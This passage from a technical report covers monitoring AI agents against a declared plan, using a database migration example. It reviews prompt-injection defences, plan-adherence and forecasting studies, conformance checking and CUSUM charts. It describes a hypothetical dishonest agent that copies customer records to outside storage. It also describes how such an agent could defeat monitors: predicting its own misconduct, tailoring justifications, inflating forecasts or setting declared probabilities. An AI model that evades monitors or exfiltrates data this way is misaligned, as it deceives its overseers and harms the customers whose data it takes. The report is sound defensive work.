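The same group later studied other models in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026). They defined ten warning signs, including a skipped phase, a repeated action and a long stretch in one phase. At least one sign appeared in 78% of ordinary runs on SWE-bench Verified and 86% on SWE-bench Pro, so an operator who investigated every sign would investigate most runs.

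How often agents strayed from the expected sequence varied widely between models. On SWE-bench Pro, the monitor recorded agents skipping a phase or patching too early in 80.7% of runs with DeepSeek-V3, 43.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.9% with MiniMax-M2.5. A limit suited to DeepSeek-V3 would be useless for MiniMax-M2.5.

Liu and colleagues measured unassisted runs before choosing a limit on how long a run could stay in one phase. The longest stretch averaged 5.64 steps in solved runs and 7.61 in unsolved ones, and they set the limit at seven. For a monitor that interrupts people, a limit between the two averages is probably too low, because many honest runs will lie above the average. A limit near the upper end of the honest runs would be a better starting point.

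None of these models is among the strongest any more. The closest measurement on late-2026 models is in *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), which had agents build 3D browser games from written specifications. A typical run took around 1,000 model calls, so it was longer than the migration. The researchers divided each run into quarters, drew up to eight operations at random from each quarter, and had a language model judge whether each operation followed the agent's original plan and, separately, whether it still served the task.

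On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its plan in every sampled operation during the first half of the run, then in 96.2% of them in the third quarter and 91.4% in the last. GPT-6 Astra stayed at 100% throughout, and Kimi K3 fell only to 98.6% in the last quarter. Nearly all the off-plan work still served the task. Typically the agent was adding something that was approved after it wrote the plan.

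In the first quarter of large tasks, only 84.5% of Kimi K3's sampled operations served the task as instructed. Over whole runs, many of its lapses broke rules about how to work, such as starting to code when told only to plan. An operator may well care more about those lapses than about GPT-6.1 Sol's additions, but counting off-plan calls would give both the same weight.

These results suggest that strong recent models stay much closer to their plans, but don't establish a trend, because the two groups measured different things. In the game study, Bai and colleagues sampled about 8% of operations, and they note that a rate of 100% means only that every sampled operation followed the plan. They also left unclear cases out of the rate.

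How often agents appear to keep their plans depends heavily on how a study counts missed steps. Oota and colleagues counted a whole plan as broken if the agent missed one step. By that rule, an agent that keeps each step 90% of the time will keep a ten-step plan in only 35% of runs, if the steps are independent. In their household simulations, agents kept 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of those with six or seven. On programming tasks, one model kept 12% of its plans.

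People also disagree about whether a step happened. Two annotators checked 100 of those household runs, and their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scoring software agreed with each of them about as poorly. Some of the apparent deviation may therefore reflect disagreement over what a vaguely worded step required. The migration's declaration avoids much of this ambiguity by listing tools and targets, which the harness can check without interpretation.

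### Forecasts of time, tokens and success

A declaration contains numbers as well as steps, and agents estimate those numbers poorly. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, and then timed the models. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models guessed too low on the median task, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

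The models couldn't reliably rank tasks either. In 11 pairs where the task that sounded harder was quicker, GPT-5 identified the slower task only twice. On six multi-step jobs with tools, such as debugging a project or building a landing page, estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. After finishing, GPT-4o reported taking 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes.

Six jobs is a tiny sample and the models are old. But Garikaparthi's explanation still applies to an agent without a clock: the model receives text, and the same text can take very different times to produce on different hardware. If the migration will take 133 minutes, a tenfold error in either direction would make the agent's estimate 13 minutes or 22 hours. The operator would do better to time some calls in a rehearsal and multiply the average by the expected number of calls. At 20 seconds each, 400 calls take 133 minutes.

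In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared eight models' estimates of their token use with their actual use on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, running each model four times per problem. Before estimating, the models could inspect the code and run preliminary commands. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, which means that the estimates accounted for about 15% of the variation. All eight models systematically underestimated their use, especially for the text they would have to read.

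Token use is hard to forecast partly because it varies between runs of the same task. On average, the highest token count among the four runs was about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases it was thirty times the lowest. The runs that used more tokens viewed and edited the same files more often, and they were not reliably more successful. A monitor that watches resource use could easily flag this honest inefficiency as suspicious. GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, while those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task.

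Agents can still miss often when they forecast a range instead of a single number. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On 48 tasks that GPT-5.4 repeated many times, the 90% ranges it stated before starting contained the actual consumption only 52.7% of the time. Ranges from a statistical model trained on earlier runs contained it 82.0% of the time.

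That statistical model's single-number predictions of token use, made before a run started, had an error 2.2% larger than the best alternative's in each case, averaged over the four sets of tasks and six models. The alternatives included the agent's own estimate. Once runs were under way, the statistical model's error was 28% smaller. Much of what determines token use apparently emerges only during the work, so a declaration fixed before call 1 has to allow for it.

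There is less evidence on how well agents predict their own success, and it comes from a small model. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B state at each step how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed, in two text-based game environments and a simulated shop. Without special training, the model's confidence was higher at a step from a successful attempt than at a step from a failed one in 46–58% of comparisons, where chance is 50%.

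Training against actual outcomes raised this to 68–85%. In live household tasks, training cut the average gap between stated confidence and success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12. But a crude predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output matched or beat the trained model in two of the three environments. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A forecast of success might therefore help an operator decide whether to assign the migration to the agent, but it is a poor basis for judging a run in progress.

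### What this means for the limits

Operators should measure honest deviation separately for each type of task, model and phase before they set limits, and set wider limits for whatever agents forecast badly. If an agent's 90% ranges contain the actual value only 52.7% of the time, and its errors follow a bell curve, the ranges need to be about 2.3 times as wide to reach 90%. Token use can run far above the usual amount, so its upper limit probably needs to be higher still.

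The migration's limit of 4.4 million tokens, 10% above the expected 4 million, now looks too tight. Bai and colleagues found a twofold spread in their token study. If honest runs of the migration vary as much, from 2.7 to 5.3 million tokens, many will exceed the limit. A database migration may be more predictable than a bug fix, but the operator should check that before relying on a 10% margin.

Other limits can stay narrow because they don't depend on how the agent works. The old database holds 30,000 records in 12 tables however efficient the agent is, and an honest run doesn't need to contact an undeclared machine. With these limits in place, a wide token limit does little harm, because stealing the data by making one extra copy takes so few tokens that a tight limit would be unlikely to catch it. Agents may also inflate their forecasts to get looser limits, which is another reason to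 base limits on measurements.

### Estimating the migration's off-plan rate

Suppose the operator has the agent rehearse the migration 20 times on a copy of the old database. The harness counts the off-plan calls. A reviewer reads those calls and enough of the rest to be satisfied that the runs were honest, because an undetected theft would become part of the baseline for judging future runs.

If the declaration described steps in words instead of listing tools and targets, a language model could do some of the labelling. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a set of model judges, including one for plan adherence, agreed with human reviewers 73% of the time on a public set of research tasks. That is too low to estimate a rate of around 5% unless a person checks the labels.

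Suppose the 20 runs, sorted from lowest to highest, contain these numbers of off-plan calls (invented for the example):

6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 21, 25, 32, 44

The total is 320 off-plan calls out of 8,000, a rate of 4.0%. If all 8,000 calls were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 8,000) = 0.22 percentage points,

and a 95% confidence interval would run from 3.6% to 4.4%. But the calls aren't independent. Repairs come in bursts, as after the network fault, and an agent that misreads a table early on may keep making them. Hathidara gives a similar warning about confidence scores: the steps of one run share an outcome, so intervals that treat them as separate evidence are too narrow.

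The remedy is to treat each run as one observation. The mean is 16 off-plan calls per run and the variance between runs is 80, so the standard error of the mean is √(80/20) = 2 calls. With 20 runs, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.09 standard errors:

16 ± 2.09 × 2 = 11.8 to 20.2 calls per run, or about 3.0% to 5.0%.

This is more than twice as wide as the first interval. Independent calls would have given a variance of 400 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 15.4 between runs, so the actual variance is 5.2 times as large. In terms of the correlation ρ between calls in the same run, with m calls per run, the inflation is

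1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The correlation ρ is only about 0.011 here, but with 400 calls per run it reduces the 8,000 calls to the equivalent of about 1,500 independent ones.

The operator's guess of 5% is defensible as a limit on the underlying rate, since it is at the top of the interval, but it would be a bad limit for a single run. A control limit has to be based on the spread between runs rather than the uncertainty about their average. Four of the 20 honest rehearsals had more than 20 off-plan calls, so an alarm set to go off above 20 would do so in about one honest run in five. If the real run is like the rehearsals, it has about a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding their highest count, 44.

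The operator should repeat the calculation for each phase. If 180 of the 320 off-plan calls occurred in the three copying phases, the rate there would be 6.0%, compared with 2.8% in the other five, and a flat 5% limit would be too strict for copying and too lenient elsewhere. GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its plan late and Kimi K3 lapsed early, which suggests that the pattern will change with the model, so a new model should have its own rehearsals.

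Twenty rehearsals would take about 44 hours of running time and 80 million tokens, so an operator may prefer to use records of other migrations. But runs on the same system tend to resemble each other. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of each stated plan was missing from the actions in 2,646 real programming sessions with a recoverable plan. About 15% of the variation in this share was between code repositories. If databases differ to the same degree, five runs on each of four databases give about as much information as 12 runs on 12 different databases.

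Rehearsals can also miss problems that an honest agent will run into. If a network fault affects one migration in 20, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 rehearsals will include one, and the first real fault will then look unlike any run the operator has seen. It is worth deliberately cutting the connection in a few extra rehearsals to see what an honest repair looks like, and leaving those runs out of the average.

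## Comparing a run with its declaration

A monitor can check each tool call against the declaration before it executes and block the call if the two conflict, or it can let the call through and add its distance from the declaration to a running score. The theft in phase 5 of the migration takes a single call, so only a blocking check can prevent it. A running score is needed to detect an agent that reads a few more customer records than it needs in every phase, because such an agent may never make a call worth blocking.

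Errors also matter more in a check than in a score. A check that wrongly stops 1% of honest calls will interrupt the migration about four times, while a score that is slightly wrong about 1% of calls will barely change.

### Blocking a call before it executes

Most evidence on blocking checks comes from research on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or database record that the agent will read. The agent may then obey them as if they came from the user. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, compare the agent's calls with a list from a planner that never sees such material. Their system works as follows:

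1. The planner receives the user's request and the definitions of the available tools. It lists the calls it expects, each with a tool name and arguments.
2. PlanGuard intercepts every call the agent proposes.
3. If the call matches an entry on the list exactly, it goes ahead.
4. If the tool isn't on the list at all, PlanGuard blocks the call.
5. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, a language model decides. It sees the request, the list, the call and the agent's stated reasoning, and it should pass harmless differences such as "lastweek" for "last_week".

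Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the planner and the judge. They told the agent to execute any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to injected commands wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. Without PlanGuard, 56.9% of the attacks meant to cause direct harm succeeded, as did 88.7% of those meant to steal data. PlanGuard reduced both rates to zero. A version without the language model in step 5, which blocked every inexact match, also stopped all the attacks, but it wrongly blocked 27.0% of harmless cases in the direct-harm group and 38.0% in the data-theft group. Adding the language model reduced these figures to 0.97% and 3.28%. The planner and the judge both add model calls, but Gong and Deng do not report the overhead.

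The perfect score is largely due to the kind of attack. InjecAgent has 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, and a planner that can't read the planted text is unlikely to list a tool that only the attacker needs. Arguments are harder to declare in advance. If a user writes "pay the bill in the email", the planner can list a payment but not the amount or the recipient. In the migration, the same copying tool can write to the new database or to outside storage. Unless its destination happens to be on the list, the theft reaches step 5, where the language model reads the agent's explanation that it is making a backup.

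PlanGuard would also be too strict for the migration if the planner had not listed diagnostic tools, because it would block all twelve calls that repaired the network fault. It would be too loose as well, because its list has no order. A copy of customer records that is legitimate in phase 5 would still pass in phase 8.

### Predicting one step at a time

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent predict its tool use one step at a time instead of planning the whole task in advance. Each time the agent chooses a call, it also names one to three tools that it might plausibly use next, without their arguments. ActGuard then compares the next call with this list.

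An unexpected tool doesn't lead to an immediate block. Instead, ActGuard looks for text that might have caused the choice. It divides earlier tool outputs into short passages, selects the five most relevant to the call, and hides each in turn. For each passage s, it computes

Δ(s) = [log P(f) − log P(f without s)] − [log P(g) − log P(g without s)],

where f is the tool the agent chose and g is the likeliest of the tools it had predicted. A small language model supplies the probabilities, and ActGuard divides each logarithm by the length of the tool's name in tokens. A positive value means that the passage favoured the unexpected tool over the expected one. A second language model reads the passages with positive values and decides whether they contain planted instructions. If so, ActGuard hides them and has the agent choose again. If not, the call goes ahead.

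When a call uses an expected tool, ActGuard searches for passages related to the call's arguments, because an attacker may change only an address and not the tool. Removing this search raised the attack success rate from 3.0% to 24.5% on one group of tasks. This is another reason for a declaration to list targets as well as tools.

Wang and colleagues also found that, with no attack, agents' one-step predictions covered their behaviour in 59–72% of cases, depending on the model, while their plans for the whole task matched in only 10–16%. The comparison favours the short forecasts, since a long plan has many more chances to be wrong. Even so, the agents failed to predict their own next tool in 28–41% of cases. At that rate, 110 to 165 of the migration's 400 calls would trigger a search. The migration's declaration avoids this by listing the tools permitted in each phase instead of predicting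 the next one.

### Checking where values come from

A third system checks as much as it can with ordinary code. In *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns the user's request into a graph of expected calls. For each argument, the graph gives a fixed value, a named field in an earlier tool's output, or an earlier output from which the agent must work out the value. Code can verify the fixed values and named fields exactly. A call that passes needs no further review. Anything else gets a score:

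S = 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × relevance + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk).

SIEVE allows calls that score at least 0.8, blocks those that score 0.5 or below, and asks the user about the rest. Necessity, a language model's estimate of whether the task needs the call, has the most influence on the score. Even with the maximum score on everything else, a call needs a necessity of at least 0.71 for SIEVE to allow it without asking the user. Checking with code first reduced model reviews from 3.60 to 2.05 per task, and the agents completed just as many tasks.

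Nineteen of 320 attacks in the main test still succeeded. In each, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in some outside document or message, and the attacker had replaced its contents. Nothing in the run showed what the original instructions had been. A declaration that includes "follow the steps in the migration guide" would have the same problem, because anyone who can edit the guide can change which actions match the declaration.

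AuthGraph, the system in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), builds two graphs. A planner that is given only the request and the tool catalogue produces the first, which lists the authorised calls and, for each sensitive argument, which tool's output may supply it. The second records what the agent did. The checker steps through both and looks for each sensitive value in the raw output of the authorised tool. In one example, the agent tries to book a flight using a code planted in a hotel listing. The booking tool is authorised, but the code should have come from the flight search, so the call fails the check. Removing this check raised the attack success rate in one test from 1% to 18%. The check can't detect a planted code if the attacker has corrupted the flight search itself. For the migration, a similar rule could require every destination address to come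 from the operator's declaration and never from a customer record.

The table gives the main results. The last column shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them, so a drop in this number includes tasks the defence wrongly obstructed.

| Defence | Benchmark | Agent's model | Successful attacks, without → with defence | Tasks completed with no attack, without → with defence |
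|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard | InjecAgent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.8% → 0% | Not reported |
| ActGuard | AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% → 2.1% | 46.7% → 48.3% |
| ActGuard | AgentDyn | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 14.1% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 26.7% |
| ActGuard | AgentDyn | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.4% → 0% | 70.0% → 60.0% |
| SIEVE | AgentLure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.1% → 5.9% | 100% → 97.5% |
| SIEVE | AgentDojo | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% → 0.3% | 89.7% → 87.6% |
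| AuthGraph | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% |
| AuthGraph | AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 39% → 2% | 53% → 51% |
| AuthGraph | AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 52% → 2% | 50% → 37% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the models and attacks differ. The jump in completed tasks with Gemini-2.5-Flash suggests that ActGuard's detailed instructions changed how that agent worked, apart from any effect on security. ActGuard roughly doubled the time per task and raised token costs by about 26%. AuthGraph took 1.87 times as long as an undefended agent and used 4.23 times as many tokens. SIEVE itself used about 4,800 of the 17,800 tokens in an average task.

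These tests mostly used fixed attacks, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that doesn't use a plan. It reruns the agent with the commands in outside text weakened, and blocks calls that the agent no longer makes in the rerun. No fixed attack got past it. When attackers knew the defence and could keep adjusting their text, 6.6% of attacks succeeded against it with Gemini 2.5, and between 29.5% and 82.0% succeeded against rival defences that had done well in the fixed tests. In a much weaker test, Liang and colleagues let an attacker who knew SIEVE's scoring rewrite each attack only once, and the attack success rate rose from 5.9% to 7.5%.

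### When nobody has planted anything

In all these experiments, the misbehaviour starts with text from an outsider, which the planner can avoid reading and a monitor can search for. Neither defence works against an agent that misbehaves of its own accord.

ActGuard would probably do worst against a dishonest agent. The agent writes both the prediction and the call, so before copying records to outside storage it could name the copying tool as a likely next step. Any search for planted instructions would find none, and the call would go ahead. A dishonest agent could also tailor the reasoning that PlanGuard's judge reads and the justification that SIEVE's relevance score compares with the request.

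The exact rules should carry over better. If someone other than the agent has written a list of permitted destinations, and outside storage isn't on it, code can block the copy whatever the agent's motive. But the attack success rates don't show how often a monitor would catch an agent that chooses when to act, stays within the permitted tools and takes only a little at a time. To catch such an agent, the monitor needs a score that builds up over the run.

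### Aligning a run with a declared sequence

Companies have for years compared logs of their work with the process they prescribed. This is called conformance checking, and it is a branch of process mining, the analysis of business processes from event logs. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main techniques. One derives rules from the process, such as "a payment always follows an approval", and counts violations. Another replays the log on a diagram of the process and counts how often it has to force a step or leave one unfinished. The third, alignment, finds the permitted sequence closest to what happened and counts the differences.

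*AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to AI agents by treating each tool call as a typed event. One reason to do this, given in *MANTRA* (2026), is that inspecting the final state doesn't reveal whether the agent followed the right procedure, and language models that judge procedure give inconsistent answers.

Suppose the migration's declaration specifies four steps for each batch of records:

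- A: read the batch from the old database
- B: count the records
- C: write them to the new database
- D: compare checksums

The log shows A, C, X, D, where X is some undeclared call. The best alignment is:

| Declared | A | B | C | – | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | A | – | C | X | D |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent skipped B and inserted X, so the total cost is 2. In the worst case nothing matches, and the monitor has to count all four declared steps as skipped and all four observed steps as inserted, for a cost of 8. Rehse and colleagues define fitness as 1 minus the actual cost divided by the worst-case cost:

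fitness = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

If each skip or insertion counts as 1, the lowest possible total is n + m − 2L, where n is the number of declared steps, m is the number of observed steps, and L is the length of the longest series of steps that both sequences contain in the same order. Here that series is A, C, D, so the total is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. When a declaration permits several sequences, the monitor has to find the closest one. *I Will Survive* (2022) notes that this can take a lot of computation.

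Fitness, like the plan-compliance measures for programming agents, does not distinguish harmless deviations from harmful ones. It is 0.75 whether X is a second attempt after a dropped connection or a copy of the batch to outside storage. Assigning the two actions different costs can separate them. If an outside copy has a cost of 20, the alignment has a total cost of 21 out of a worst case of 27, and fitness falls to 0.22.

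Fitness also becomes less sensitive to each deviation as runs get longer. If an agent performs all 400 calls in its declaration plus one extra call, the theft, its fitness is 1 − 1/801, or 0.999. If the extra calls are instead twelve honest repairs, its fitness is 1 − 12/812, or 0.985, which is worse than the score for the theft. A running score should therefore add up weighted deviations rather than average fitness over the whole run.

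If a run is checked at call 200, while it is still going, an ordinary alignment would treat the remaining 200 calls as skipped. *Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation* (2021) instead compares the log so far with the beginnings of permitted sequences. In the batch example, a log of A, C would score 1 for the missing count and nothing for the checksums the agent hasn't reached.

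If every skipped step and every inserted call counts as one deviation, a new call can raise the running total by at most 1, because the monitor can always treat the call as an insertion. This makes the increase a useful score for each call, but it can react late to skipped steps. If the agent jumps from A straight to D, treating D as an insertion adds 1 to the total, while treating B and C as skipped adds 2. The monitor uses the smaller count, so the second missing step appears in the total only when the next call also fits the later part of the sequence.

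Alignment suits the order of phases and short repeated routines like the batch. It doesn't suit the migration as a whole, because the declaration lets the agent order its calls freely within a phase. In that case, the monitor can score each permitted call as 0 and each off-plan call as 1, or higher if the call is more worrying.

### Scoring surprise

Not every permitted call is equally likely, and a declaration with probabilities can take this into account. The surprise of a call is

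surprise = −log p,

where p is the probability the declaration gave to what happened. Suppose that in phase 5 the declared probabilities are 80% for a copy, 15% for a check and 5% for anything else. With natural logarithms, a copy scores 0.22, a check 1.90 and anything else 3.00. An agent that behaves exactly as declared averages

0.80 × 0.22 + 0.15 × 1.90 + 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.61

per call. The monitor can subtract this average, so that an honest run's score should hover around zero.

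This alone doesn't solve the problem of the network fault, because the twelve repair calls score about 36 in total and the theft only 3. Dividing the 5% into 4.9% for diagnostic calls and 0.1% for copying data anywhere else raises the theft's score to 6.9. The repair still scores far too much, because the calculation treats each diagnostic call as independent of the last, although these calls come in bursts. If the declaration gives an 80% chance that one diagnostic call follows another, the whole repair scores 3.0 + 11 × 0.22, or about 5.5, which is less than the theft.

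The score measures rarity, which isn't the same as harm. An honest but unusually careful agent might devote 25% of its calls to checks and 70% to copies. This raises its average surprise by 0.17 per call, or about 25 over the 150 calls of the three copying phases, which is as much as eight off-plan calls would add. An agent that replaces two checks with copies lowers its total by about 3.3, enough to hide one off-plan call. An event with a declared probability of zero has infinite surprise, so whoever writes the declaration needs to leave a small probability for unforeseen events. If the acting agent sets the probabilities, it can assign high ones to its own misconduct, which then adds little to the score.

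An operator with too few rehearsals to estimate probabilities could take them from a language model. ActGuard does something similar when it compares the probabilities of tool names, and removing that part cut task completion from 52.5% to 43.0% in one test. But ActGuard measures only how the probabilities change when it hides a passage. The raw values may not match how often honest agents use each tool, so the operator would still need to check them against rehearsals.

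### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can compare a run with a declaration written in ordinary words, where exact matching would fail. PlanGuard's results show that language models are good at recognising harmless variation, but judges that catch about the same share of attacks can differ greatly in how often they raise false alarms. In ActGuard's tests, GPT-4o-mini flagged 98.5% of the planted passages it reviewed and GPT-5-mini flagged 97.4%. But only 69.0% of the passages GPT-4o-mini flagged contained planted instructions, compared with 87.5% for GPT-5-mini. Agents under attack completed 24.0% of their tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 47.5% with GPT-5-mini.

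A judge's rating of the declaration may also be a poor guide to what the agent will do. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate plans for household tasks from 0 to 3. Plans that DeepSeek-V4 wrote and then followed without enforcement averaged 2.84, but the agent completed only 48% of the tasks. When the same model generated several candidate plans, tried each and kept the best attempt, the plans averaged 2.53 and it completed 91% of the tasks. Within each method, the correlation between a plan's rating and success on that task never exceeded 0.181.

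For the migration, it makes sense to follow SIEVE and have the judge review only the calls that code can't settle. For each one, the judge should see the call, its result and the relevant row of the declaration. It should probably not see the agent's explanation, at least until it has recorded a first verdict, because a dishonest agent would write a persuasive one. The verdict can then count towards the running score instead of stopping the run by itself.

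### What a declaration has to beat

A monitor may not need a declaration if it can spot misbehaviour by comparing the agent's actions with the user's request. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Actions Go Off-Task* with agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Their benchmark, MisActBench, contains 2,264 actions from 558 runs. Three people labelled each action, with high agreement, and classed 1,000 as off-task. An off-task action obeys planted instructions, causes harm the user didn't want, or has nothing to do with the task. Inefficient or unsuccessful actions don't count as off-task if they are a genuine attempt at the task.

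The detector DeAction takes as input the request, a summary of the run so far, the current screen and the proposed action. A quick check approves actions that clearly serve the request. For all other actions, a language model checks for planted instructions, determines what the action does, predicts its result and compares that result with the request. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction found 76.8% of the off-task actions, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were off-task.

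Two earlier detectors did much worse. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of them, InferAct, found 96.0% of off-task actions, but only 48.4% of its flags were correct. That is hardly better than flagging every action, which would be correct 44% of the time on this benchmark.

When DeAction flagged an action in live tests, it gave the agent the reason and let it try again. On 50 tasks with planted instructions, this cut the attack success rate from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. On ordinary tasks, Claude's success rate fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, and the OpenAI agent's rose from 26.0% to 30.7%. DeAction added 7.2 seconds per step on average, which would lengthen the 133-minute migration by about 48 minutes.

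DeAction was weaker at detecting problems that the agent itself caused. It found 89.9% of actions that obeyed planted instructions, 73.8% of harmful actions with no outside cause and 67.7% of irrelevant ones. Such harmful actions were too rare to collect in large numbers, so Ning and colleagues also created some. They had a language model choose a plausible mistake, such as deleting the original video after extracting its subtitles, and inserted it into an otherwise normal run. Nobody tried to hide these mistakes, so the detection rate for deliberate misconduct could well be lower.

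False flags are a bigger problem for long runs. DeAction's results imply that, with GPT-5.1 Thinking, it flagged about 86 of the 1,264 legitimate actions, or 6.8%. In a migration with 399 honest calls and one theft, the same rates would give about 27 false flags and a 77% chance of catching the theft. Fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct, compared with 89.9% on the benchmark, where almost half the actions were off-task.

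A declaration could improve on this in two ways. First, code can compare a call's destination with a declared list almost without error, which removes many doubtful cases. Second, the declaration contains information that the request lacks. Ning and colleagues told their annotators to accept any action that could plausibly support the task, and copying customer records in phase 8 plausibly supports a request to move them. Only the declaration shows that the copying should have ended by call 300.

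Whether this helps in practice is still unknown, because Ning and colleagues didn't give their detector a declared plan. A fair test would run the same detector on the same migrations twice, first with only the request and then with the declaration as well, and compare how many thefts it catches at the same rate of false flags. That rate would have to be below 0.25% for the monitor to flag fewer than one honest call per migration on average.

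## Control charts and CUSUM for gradual drift

An honest agent can make about 20 off-plan calls in 400 during a migration and stay within its declared 5% limit, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when there are too many. Manufacturers faced a similar problem a century ago, because every production line makes some faulty parts and stopping the line for each one was impractical. Walter Shewhart developed the control chart for this problem. It became the basis of statistical process control, the practice of measuring how much a process normally varies and investigating only when it varies more. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitoring deployed language models is the same kind of problem.

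### Common and special causes

Statistical process control distinguishes two sources of variation. Common causes are the small, ordinary influences that affect every run, such as a slow reply that makes the agent repeat a query. Special causes come from outside the normal process. Examples are the network fault in phase 5 and an agent that has started collecting customer records for itself. A control chart can show that a special cause is probably present, but a person has to find out which one.

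A Shewhart chart plots one number per period and raises an alarm when it falls outside limits, usually set three standard deviations either side of the normal average. If the numbers follow a bell curve, an undisturbed process will trigger a false alarm in about 0.27% of periods. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applied such limits to groups of simulated AI agents that learn from each other, but limits fixed at the start also raised alarms over ordinary learning.

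For the migration, the natural number to plot is the count of off-plan calls in each phase. With 50 calls and an honest rate of 5%, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is

√(50 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 1.54,

so the upper limit is 2.5 + 3 × 1.54 = 7.1, and the monitor raises an alarm at 8 off-plan calls. The lower limit is below zero and has no use here.

If the calls are independent, an honest phase has a 0.32% chance of containing 8 or more off-plan calls, and a run of eight phases has a 2.5% chance of at least one false alarm. The average run length, the expected time to a false alarm, is 1/0.0032, or about 314 phases (15,700 calls, or 39 migrations).

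If the off-plan rate rises to 15%, a phase will contain 7.5 off-plan calls on average, and the chart will catch the rise in 48% of phases. The average wait is about two phases, or 104 calls, if the rise happens at the start of a phase. Part of this delay comes from waiting for each phase to end before counting. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about surgical results that hospitals tally by month or quarter.

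A bigger weakness is that the chart tests each phase separately. In the earlier example of drift, an agent makes one off-plan call per phase up to call 200 and six per phase after that. Six is below the limit, so the chart never raises an alarm, even though four such phases in a row would be very unlikely in an honest run.

One way to use earlier evidence is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which plots an average of all calls so far, giving older calls less and less weight. A common version reduces the weight according to clock time. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns that agents act at very different speeds, so a rate that suits one agent may be wrong for another. The paper notes that the cumulative sum (CUSUM) avoids this problem because it counts observations instead of minutes.

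### Deriving CUSUM

E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954. To derive it for the migration, compare two explanations of the record. One is that the off-plan rate was 5% throughout, and the other is that it jumped to 15% at some call ν. Each call from ν onwards supports one explanation or the other by the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities:

- an off-plan call scores ln(0.15/0.05) = +1.10
- any other call scores ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.11

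If the monitor knew ν, it could add up the scores from that call onwards. Since it doesn't, it uses whichever starting call gives the largest total. It can find this total without a search, because once the sum from some starting call has fallen below zero, leaving those calls out will always give a larger total. The monitor therefore only needs to keep one number:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t), with S_0 = 0,

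where z_t is the score of call t. It raises an alarm when S_t first reaches a threshold h. Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023), in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*, give the same formula for monitoring hospitals, with a patient's death in place of an off-plan call.

Ten ordinary calls cancel one off-plan call, so the sum tends to grow only if more than about one call in eleven is off-plan. With six off-plan calls per phase, as in the example, the sum gains 6 × 1.10 − 44 × 0.11 = 1.76 in each phase after call 200. If the off-plan calls are evenly spaced, a threshold of 6.3 gives an alarm during phase 8. This is better than the Shewhart chart, which gives no alarm, but the alarm comes after the agent has finished copying.

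Restarting the sum at zero keeps past good behaviour from offsetting later misbehaviour. An honest agent's score averages about −0.05 per call, so without the restart the sum would be around −10 after 200 honest calls. If the agent then went off plan 15% of the time, the sum would take about 145 calls to return to zero. In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) simulated this effect on charts of surgical deaths, with a normal death rate of 10% and six deaths in a row inserted at patients 94 to 99. At patient 100, every CUSUM chart was over its limit, compared with 32% of charts that used a running total without a restart.

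### Delay against false alarms

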